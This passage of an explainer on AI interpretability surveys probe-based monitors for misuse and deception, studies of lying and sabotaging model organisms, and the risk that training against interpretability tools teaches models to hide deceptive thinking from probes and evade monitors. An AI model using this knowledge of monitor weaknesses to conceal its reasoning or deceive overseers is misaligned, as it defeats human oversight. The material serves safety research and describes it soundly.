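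The most common measure of a probe's accuracy, the AUROC, is a poor guide to how many harmful examples the probe will catch when it can flag only a few harmless ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained such statements when its threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent.

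These false alarm rates are also for single turns, and an agent's run can have many turns. If a probe flags 1 per cent of harmless turns at random, it will flag at least one turn in 39 per cent of harmless 50-turn runs. But false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would reduce this figure.

The AgentDecept result is also weak evidence about what a deceptive model represents. Gemini models produced the runs, but the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe therefore had access only to what GLM-4.7-Flash could infer from the text.

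### Two-stage monitors in Gemini and Claude

Developers can reduce false alarms by using a second monitor, which takes more compute, to check whatever the probe flags. Suppose a language model checks the 10,009 flagged conversations in the example. If it also has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 8 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so one flag in 13 is correct. The language model reads only 1 per cent of the traffic, and people can check the conversations it flags in about nine hours.

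The first stage only decides what to check more carefully, so developers can set its threshold low and miss fewer harmful conversations. But the second stage helps much less if both stages make the same mistakes. If half of the probe's false alarms are chemistry lessons that the language model also flags, about 5,000 false alarms will remain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language model were less correlated than those of two language models. This is a good reason to combine monitors that use different evidence, even when neither is better alone.

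Anthropic's system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Sonnet is writing. If the score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange and scores it too, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which measures a system's performance without putting its decisions into effect.

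The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage. The system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for the earlier system. It used about a fortieth of the compute of a design in which a language model read everything. People spent an estimated 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that probes can help stop human attackers in one well-defined area, but the tests didn't cover deception by the model itself.

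Google DeepMind's design applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The probe's classification stands when the score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts with scores in between. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that the ranking could change. The company used these findings when it deployed probes against misuse in Gemini.

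Google DeepMind's interpretability team would like to extend this approach to scheming and sabotage. The team suggests adding a stage in which AI agents investigate flagged behaviour by changing the circumstances and examining the model's internals. This would cost too much to do for every conversation, but less than using human investigators. Interpretability would then be used twice, first to screen every conversation cheaply and later to explain a few individual acts.

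### Probes for deception

In misuse monitoring, people can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it. A model's own deception is much harder to label, because the label depends on what the model believed. Researchers hope that a model can't deceive anyone without representing the deception somewhere internally. In 2024, Anthropic built simple linear probes to pick out the prompts on which sleeper agents would misbehave. It trained them on small, generic datasets that required no special knowledge of those models.

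The best-known study of deception probes is by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe and repeat its method in *Did you lie?*. Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a factual statement that stops five words before its end. The probe learns to tell which kind of instruction the model received, using the activations at the last five tokens. To test an answer, researchers average the probe's scores over the answer's tokens and compare the average with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

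The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced detection on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The probe still worked, but small technical choices evidently affect detection a great deal at such low false alarm rates.

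Cooney and colleagues then tested several lie detectors on models that had learned to lie in training, rather than models instructed to lie. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

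| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The first probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. A language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may contribute to a wider audit but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

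Narrow training data explains some of these failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs of examples learn shortcuts, which fail after trivial changes to the text. Adding as few as four writing styles to the training data made the probes work on new styles too. Some of the probes detected that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not its answer was false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and finds that one trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in ordinary chats.

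In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results from probes trained on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. They avoid some of the labelling problem by using falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. For example, the model says it succeeded after a tool reported a failure. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they asked a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

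On one set of these tests, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a low false alarm rate. When 1 per cent of harmless steps were flagged, the best probe on a large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotaged runs than a strong text monitor did. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set.

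The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, both of which could affect the activations that the probes used. But the probes must have detected more than the instruction to sabotage, because the harmless steps in the test included those that an agent took after it received the instruction and before it started its hidden task. The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps from the test itself, so the false alarm rate could be higher in real use.

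Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their method on seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, but comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well on average. Their own model secretly promotes a fictional company to business customers, and the probe caught 94 per cent of its denials to them. It caught only 2 per cent when the model denied this goal to users of the free version, to whom it doesn't promote the company. This is a serious limitation for an audit, which has to find a goal before the model acts on it, but less serious for a monitor that is running when the model acts.

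These results don't show that probes detect strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a misleading prompt may change what the model believes. They also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while another system penalised any mention of nationality. In its summaries, the model described the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the other system or just acquired a habit of criticising certain nationalities, and researchers can't tell which from the summaries alone. Monitoring may also change how models represent things, especially if developers train them against the monitor, so a probe that is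 accurate now may not remain accurate.

### Truth and what people believe

The hardest monitoring problem is to find out what a model believes when people can't check the answer. Alignment researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a model might write a large program and claim that the program is secure, while representing internally that it has a flaw no reviewer would find. A reliable probe for truth would reveal that the model doesn't believe its own claim. Eliciting latent knowledge is closely related to informed oversight, in which whoever judges an AI's actions has access to what the AI knew when it chose them.

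Researchers can train such a probe only on statements that people can label. In Sam Marks's example, the model represents both "this is true" and "humans believe this", and the two agree on every labelled statement. We can see what goes wrong with a simple model. Suppose the relevant part of the activations is *tu* + *hv*, where *t* is 1 if the statement is true, *h* is 1 if people believe it, and both are otherwise 0. The directions *u* and *v* are at right angles. A probe with weights *w* gives the score

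*t*(*w*·*u*) + *h*(*w*·*v*).

In the training data *t* always equals *h*, so the labels determine only the sum of *w*·*u* and *w*·*v*. Training usually favours the smallest weights that fit, which rely more on whichever representation is stronger. If *v* is three times as long as *u* and the sum is 1, these weights give *w*·*u* = 0.1 and *w*·*v* = 0.9. A true statement that nobody believes then scores 0.1, and a false one that everyone believes scores 0.9. The probe would make no errors on the labelled data but would be wrong when truth and human belief differ, which is when we need it.

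Collin Burns's method of finding a truth direction without labels has the same problem. It searches for a direction that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, and a direction representing "humans believe this" also does that.

Some evidence suggests that truth probes have trouble where truth and people's opinions diverge. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on any of five types of truth work on the others, but fail to detect lies that flatter the user's opinion. Training on every type together solved this, which suggests that the model has a more general representation of truth. But this training was possible only because the researchers knew which answers were lies.

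Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on politically sensitive questions has the same limitation. Models developed in China sometimes repeated official positions that they appeared not to believe, and the probes distinguished these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled which answers were true, so a probe for what people outside China generally believe might have done equally well.

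To tell truth from human belief, Marks proposes first collecting all the features that separate the labelled true and false statements well. Researchers could then accept a new statement only if every one of these features marks it as true. If that was too strict, they could use their rough understanding of the mechanism to discard the features that depend on social reasoning. They wouldn't need to know exactly which notion of truth the model uses, because "true" and "believed by humans" differ enough for a rough explanation to show the difference.

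He pointed to a similar success with image classifiers. In a standard set of bird pictures, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Researchers roughly identified which attention heads dealt with texture, colour and location, and ablated those most likely to respond to misleading cues. The classifier then worked better on pictures where the background didn't match, without better labels.

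Greenblatt thought the plan was reasonable overall but doubted that it would work well. He feared that thousands of features would each look somewhat like truth, in which case requiring all of them to agree would reject nearly every statement. If each feature independently accepts 99 per cent of true statements, 97 per cent of true statements pass three features, but practically none pass 30,000. Discarding features by their connections might not help, because the features might all seem to depend on social reasoning to a similar degree. The connections could also be numerous and individually weak, in which case a rough explanation would miss much of what mattered. The model also might not represent truth, as distinct from human belief, clearly enough for any single feature to capture it.

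He also asked why selecting a feature should work better than training a probe. To do better, selection has to add information that the labels don't contain, and he doubted that the features themselves would provide it. The bird pictures might be an easy case, in which researchers could damage much of the network without harming the result. He considered the connections more promising, but thought researchers could study a probe's connections too. They could train several different truth probes, trace what each depends on, and keep the ones that don't rely on judgements about people.

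Marks was excited by this combination, though he suspected that features would be easier to trace than probes. The combination would require more understanding of the network than ordinary monitoring does, because researchers would have to explain the parts that feed into each probe well enough to rule out a strong influence from human belief. They wouldn't need to explain the rest of the network.

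## Using interpretability to shape training

Developers could use what they learn about a model's internals to change how they train it, whereas a monitor only looks for bad behaviour while people use the model. The option that requires the least coverage is to study the internals and then change the training data or method by hand. Developers can also check a model early in training and restart if it looks bad, or alter a few chosen directions in its activations while it trains. The most demanding option is to put an interpretability tool into the loss, so that training pushes the model to score well on it.

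### Changing the data or method by hand

A rough clue from the model's internals helped Anthropic's auditors trace Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian to faulty translations in its training data. A developer in this position can remove the translations, retrain, and count how often the new model answers in Russian. If the count doesn't fall, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the developer has lost one training run. This use requires only a partial understanding of the network because the developer can test the change from the model's answers alone.

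Model diffing makes such insights easier to find. Researchers compare a model before and after a change, so they can ignore whatever the two versions share. Google DeepMind suggests using it to show safety researchers what their techniques actually taught a model. In one study its team supervised, researchers compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The models differed mainly in a few behaviors, such as going back to check an earlier step. The original models could already do this when prompted, but were poor at determining when to do it.

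Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used diffing in *BLOCK-EM* to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. On unrelated prompts, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40 per cent.

To find out what had changed, they ran both versions on 44 general prompts and recorded the features of a sparse autoencoder at the 20th of the model's 32 layers. For each feature *k* they calculated

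Δ*ₖ* = (average activity in the misaligned model) − (average activity in the original).

A feature can change without affecting the model's behaviour, so the researchers tested the features that changed most. Steering the original model along a feature's direction had to make it misaligned, and steering the misaligned model the opposite way had to realign it. They then compared how much each feature could change behaviour before too many answers became incoherent, and kept the best 20 of the more than 60,000 features in the dictionary, or less than 0.04 per cent.

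The causal tests helped identify which features to restrain. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu later tried to prevent the misalignment by restraining features during training, using random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, reduced the misalignment less than using the causally tested ones, or not at all.

### Checking early and starting again

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* suggests abandoning bad training runs early, which gives developers more attempts for the same money. Developers would use the interpretability signal only to choose between models, which puts much less optimization pressure on it than training on it does.

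The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why with an example. Suppose developers have a list of training methods, of which 10 per cent produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass. A tiny change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it without becoming aligned.

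If the developers pick methods at random until a model passes, the model they keep has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, because by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If they put the test into the loss instead, training will probably make the tiny change whenever a model would have failed. Nearly every model will then pass, and the chance of alignment will stay at about 10 per cent.

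In this example 18 per cent of models pass, so the developers need between five and six attempts on average. Choosing one model out of five or six is only about 2.5 bits of selection, and it doesn't change any model's weights. Training on the test would use the test result at every step to decide how to adjust billions of weights.

The example assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that either many of them will work, because alignment is easy, or almost none will. Each failed run should then make the developers more pessimistic about the remaining methods. According to the post, selection achieves little when both the methods and the test are poor. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Adding tests helps if they are independent. Two tests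 as good as the one in the first example would raise the chance from 10 to 90 per cent.

Developers use earlier test results to decide which training methods to try next, so information about the test leaks into the training method. Ordinary machine learning has the same problem with validation data, but there it usually does much less harm than training on the data would.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can be better than using it only for selection if training makes more models aligned. Suppose rewarding a model for passing the test early in training shapes its values before they become fixed, so that 60 per cent of models end up aligned instead of 10. Every model might then pass the test, making it useless as a check, but 60 per cent is better than the 50 per cent that selection achieved. Nobody knows whether training would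 have this effect, so the reply supports neither policy in general.

It does give a good reason to check early. A weak model is less able to fool a test than a finished one, so discarding models early probably works better than discarding them at the end. It is also cheaper, since few companies could afford to throw away several finished models that cost billions of dollars each. The reply also recommends using good tests on disposable runs to learn which training methods to drop. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes a similar case for detectors, which researchers can use to compare ways of preventing or removing misalignment.

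An early check needs a signal that already works at that stage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a method by Fierro and Roger that compares the change in a model's weights with a direction known to produce misalignment. If *d* is the change so far and *m* is the known direction, they calculate

cos *θ* = (*d*·*m*) / (‖*d*‖ ‖*m*‖),

which rises towards 1 as the weights move in the bad direction. This can detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning without anyone testing the model's behaviour, but the evidence so far comes from models with 7 billion parameters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies a much earlier stage. It extracts directions for traits such as evil at successive points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, and steers the model with them to find out when each direction begins to affect behaviour. Before that point, a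 check that relies on the direction would be meaningless.

### Intervening on chosen directions

Developers can also influence what a model learns from data they don't change. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. They can do this by training a sparse autoencoder and having people interpret its features. During fine-tuning they remove these directions from the activations. For a direction *v* of length 1, they replace the activations *h* with

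*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

The model can no longer use the concept to fit the data, so it has to fit them in another way.

A simple example shows why this can change what the model learns. Suppose that fine-tuning must raise the model's tendency to give bad financial advice by 10 units. The tendency is *n* + 3*g*, where *n* is a narrow habit of giving bad financial advice and *g* is a general disposition to do harm, and both start at 0. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to its coefficient, so training ends at *n* = 1 and *g* = 3. Nine of the 10 units then come from *g*, which also affects the model's behavior on other subjects. If researchers remove *g* during training, *n* must reach 10, and the model learns only the narrow habit.

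*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tried, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. Every new model requires an autoencoder and people to interpret its features, and nobody has shown that CAFT works across a wide range of models.

Preventative steering does nearly the opposite, adding the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stopping afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this with a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. Given a description of the trait, an automatic process computes the vector by contrasting the model's activations when it does and doesn't show the trait, and picks the layer where steering has the most effect.

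*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector means training doesn't have to move the model in that direction. Suppose the data fit best when activity along the evil direction is 3. Normally, training would change the weights until they supplied all 3 units. If the researchers supply all 3 instead, training doesn't push the weights to change in this respect, and the activity returns to 0 when the steering stops. If they supply only 2, training will change the weights to supply the remaining 1. *VSPO* (2026) also uses steering vectors in reinforcement learning, but to make a model acquire a behaviour permanently.

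Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried a third kind of intervention on their 20 features. They left the activations alone and added a penalty to the loss. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

*λ* × ReLU(*z* − *z*₀)²,

where *z* is its activity in the model being trained, *z*₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original, and *λ* sets the strength. If *z*₀ is 2, the feature costs nothing until its activity exceeds 2, and at 5 it costs 9*λ*.

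Setting *λ* to 1,000 reduced misaligned answers from 40 to 21 per cent. Raising it to 100,000 reduced them to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the 20th worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 38 to 3 per cent with hardly any extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as the training in this experiment intended.

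The same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained the model on other subjects. At one setting of *λ*, using them reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model gave about 4 per cent less of the bad advice it was supposed to learn. By the researchers' own measurements, this was a better trade-off than with preventative steering.

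These results come from a single pass through the training data. When the researchers trained for several more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They found other features in the same layer that could now cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. So penalising 20 features was enough for a short training run, but in a longer run the model could come to rely on other features in the layer.

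Google DeepMind expects that enough training will break any intervention of this kind, and is most optimistic about nudging a model from one solution towards another. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) explains why a nudge is easier. If a model can only do well on a task by breaking the intervention, training will eventually break it. But if the model can also do well by learning the solution the developers want, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. CAFT worked in such a case, because the model could fit the data by learning the narrow habit.

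### Features as rewards

Developers can also use a model's internals to score its answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model states as fact. Their company, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the approach. In *intentional design*, Goodfire says it aims to steer training with interpretability, whereas developers now mostly train a model and correct it afterwards.

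Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction is good, and the model receives a higher reward when they score it highly. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check facts.

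With the complete system, hallucinations fell by 58 per cent. The model's own answers accounted for only 10 points of this. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Without training against the probes, the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced hallucinations by about 31 per cent, so roughly half the benefit didn't depend on that training.

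The trained model's answers contained as many factual claims as before, so its 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini. The researchers also used Gemini to evaluate the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its judgements could have affected both the rewards and the evaluation. They checked many of these judgements by hand.

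The two probes that supplied the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote. The researchers found that learning good corrections was easier for the model than fooling the probes, but they accept that this might change with more training. The method requires us to understand few of the network's parts, but the probes must stay accurate on whatever text the model learns to write.

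### Putting the tool in the loss

With a tool in the loss, training minimises something like

*L* = *L*_task + *λD*,

where *D* is how much unwanted thinking the tool detects. Training can reduce *D* by making the model stop thinking this way, or by moving the thinking to where the tool doesn't detect it. Both give the same score. In a 2022 remark that Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it this way: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

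The unexplained part of the network is a much bigger problem in training than in an audit. If a tool covers 99 per cent of a network and a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in it, an audit will miss the flaw one time in a hundred. Training against the tool removes the flaw from the 99 per cent, so if it remains, it will be in the other 1 per cent. The same applies to the other components of coverage, because training can exploit a poor fit, an untested kind of input or an occasional error as easily as a missing part.

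A tool that training can't get around would thus have to cover nearly everything. Byrnes thinks that training a language model directly against an interpretability tool is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless researchers someday understand models well enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose the tool they need to tell when a model misbehaves.

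Nanda's longlist also has a less ambitious version, in which training could game the tool, but doing so is hard enough that training tends to find aligned solutions instead. Suppose that open deception adds nothing to the task loss, honesty adds 5 units and hidden deception adds 7. Without the tool, training favours open deception. If the tool adds a penalty of 6 for deception it detects, honesty has the lowest total loss. But if the model becomes more capable and hidden deception adds only 4, training will favour hidden deception. This version therefore needs less coverage, but it depends on how much each behaviour adds to the loss, which nobody can currently measure and which may change during training.

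The 2022 disagreement over whether to keep interpretability tools for audits or use them in training was partly about how much a model skilled at deception would have to reason about its deception. Nanda, who preferred audits, expected an audit to find a lot of this reasoning. The others thought there might be very little, in which case an audit after training would come too late.

By 2026, Nanda was arguing that researchers should study the use of model internals in training, though he doesn't know whether developers should ever train their most capable models this way. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be a valuable independent test.

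A commenter replied that the order of the checks matters. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals, but if they train on the internals and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method of this kind until someone proved that it makes models hide things. Nanda answered that the internals offer many different checks. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or an activation oracle might still work.

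He is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining. A model trained against one frozen probe may escape only that probe, so developers could probably train a new one afterwards. If they replace the probe regularly, such as every hundred steps, they select for a model that no probe can read. Retraining the probe would probably make the method more effective in the short term, which would tempt developers to do it.

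*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, finds in experiments that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from answers it hadn't generated itself during that training, and when a strong penalty kept it close to the original model. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues identify the same risk of evasion for detectors that read a model's internals. Developers would have to meet conditions like those in the FAR.AI study before expecting honesty, and a good result with one model and detector doesn't guarantee the same with others.

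Byrnes suggests that a different kind of AI might avoid the problem. In his simplified picture of the brain, one system learns beliefs by predicting what will happen, and a separate system learns which beliefs and plans are desirable. In an AI built this way, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs and influence the reward, but the reward would change only the desires, so training would have no direct way to disguise the beliefs. Training could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the tool happened to miss, so Byrnes claims only that the idea isn't obviously doomed. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires like this, and it isn't clear that anyone could make them do so without losing performance.

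### The alternative of better data

Google DeepMind says researchers must always compare methods that use interpretability to shape training with improving the data or the loss, which is an extremely strong baseline. Developers can improve either with their existing training systems, whereas most uses of a model's internals would require changing those systems.

One simple method is inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then produce the bad answers because the prompt asked for them, so training is less likely to make it worse in general. This resembles preventative steering, except that the researchers supply the trait in words. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to about 3 per cent. The paper itself recommends stopping fine-tuning early, which is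 even simpler and needs no new data and no knowledge of the model's internals. The researchers evaluated early stopping on models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

These simpler methods may remove less misalignment than they seem to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three of them: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and training on good examples afterwards. Some models trained this way gave no misaligned answers in standard tests, but did when the prompt contained cues that resembled the original training data. All three still made misalignment less common, even with the cues.

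Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that blocking features gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompting. But they measured misalignment with general prompts, so the same doubt applies to their result until someone tests their models with cues from the financial data. Google DeepMind expects using a model's internals to help most where better data are hard to get. Its example is a model that behaves well in training but not in the real world. In that case, every answer the developers see during training may already look right.

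## Learning from networks, forecasting and policy uses

Developers audit, monitor and retrain a model to make it safe enough to deploy. With microscope AI, they would instead extract what the model had learned for people to use, and never deploy the model itself. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives Google Translate as an example. A linguist with good enough interpretability tools could read the knowledge of languages that the network uses to translate, rather than only getting translations from it.

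How much of a network people have to understand depends on how much of its work they want to take over. To extract one idea, researchers have to find only the part that holds it. Leaving the rest unexplained matters little, because they can test the idea in the world. For example, if a weather model yields a new rule about storms, meteorologists can check the rule against past storms. But to do without an AI agent, people would have to understand everything that makes it competent.

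### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Some of the best evidence that people can learn new ideas from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and now plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

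The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers took the activations *z* at each step of these continuations and searched for a direction *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that *v*·*z* was higher along the continuation AlphaZero chose than along worse ones.

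Fewer than 2 in 100 of these directions passed the researchers' two tests for concepts worth teaching. The first test kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

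Each grandmaster solved 12 to 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move 13 times before studying the solutions and 24 times afterwards, out of about 52 puzzles each time. One grandmaster improved from 0 to 5, and another improved only from 6 to 7.

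In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, White would be losing.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles can't average 0.85 with a standard error below about 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely in players who already look for such moves. They did test it on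 the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

The study required understanding very little of the network. In AlphaZero's games, the activations at one of the two layers studied span 8,269 dimensions, and the researchers informally treat that number as a proxy for the number of concepts. They taught 13 concepts, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles. AlphaZero's strength also depends on its search through possible continuations, which people couldn't carry out even if they knew every concept.

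The researchers also found it hard to say what the concepts were, so they taught them through examples instead. In 2019, Olah had expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improved, up to about human level, and then increasingly alien. If he is right, the knowledge people would most like to extract will be the hardest to put into words. People might then have to follow a network's plan without understanding why it works, which would bring back much of the danger that microscope AI was supposed to remove.

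### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers have also begun to extract ideas from models of biology. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

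Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, but not to fragment length. Goodfire then built simple classifiers that don't use Pleiades and tested them on 25 people from a different study, using AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

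| What the simple classifier uses | AUROC | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The nine features were enough to suggest a hypothesis that doctors can test without the network. But the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire also says length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The test was Goodfire's own, and Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, so this isn't independent confirmation. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

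A feature can also be less general than its label suggests. One feature of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, applied the feature to its test genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on the same model.

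These studies make AI more useful to science, but they reduce the risk from AI agents only if people use the resulting knowledge instead of building agents. Olah expects agents to be more competitive than microscopes, but thinks people might still rely on microscopes for quite some time if they had very good interpretability tools and the leading group of developers was far ahead of the next. That group could use the time to learn how to align agents.

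### Predicting what later models will do

Forecasters want to know about networks that nobody has trained yet, so even a complete explanation of one network wouldn't help them if the next one worked differently. They need mechanisms that recur across networks, and a few might be enough. Olah would like much of the field to catalogue such mechanisms. For example, his team found that many image classifiers detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two.

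Induction heads are the original example in language models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that these heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* cites this as a sign that models may gain abilities rapidly during training.

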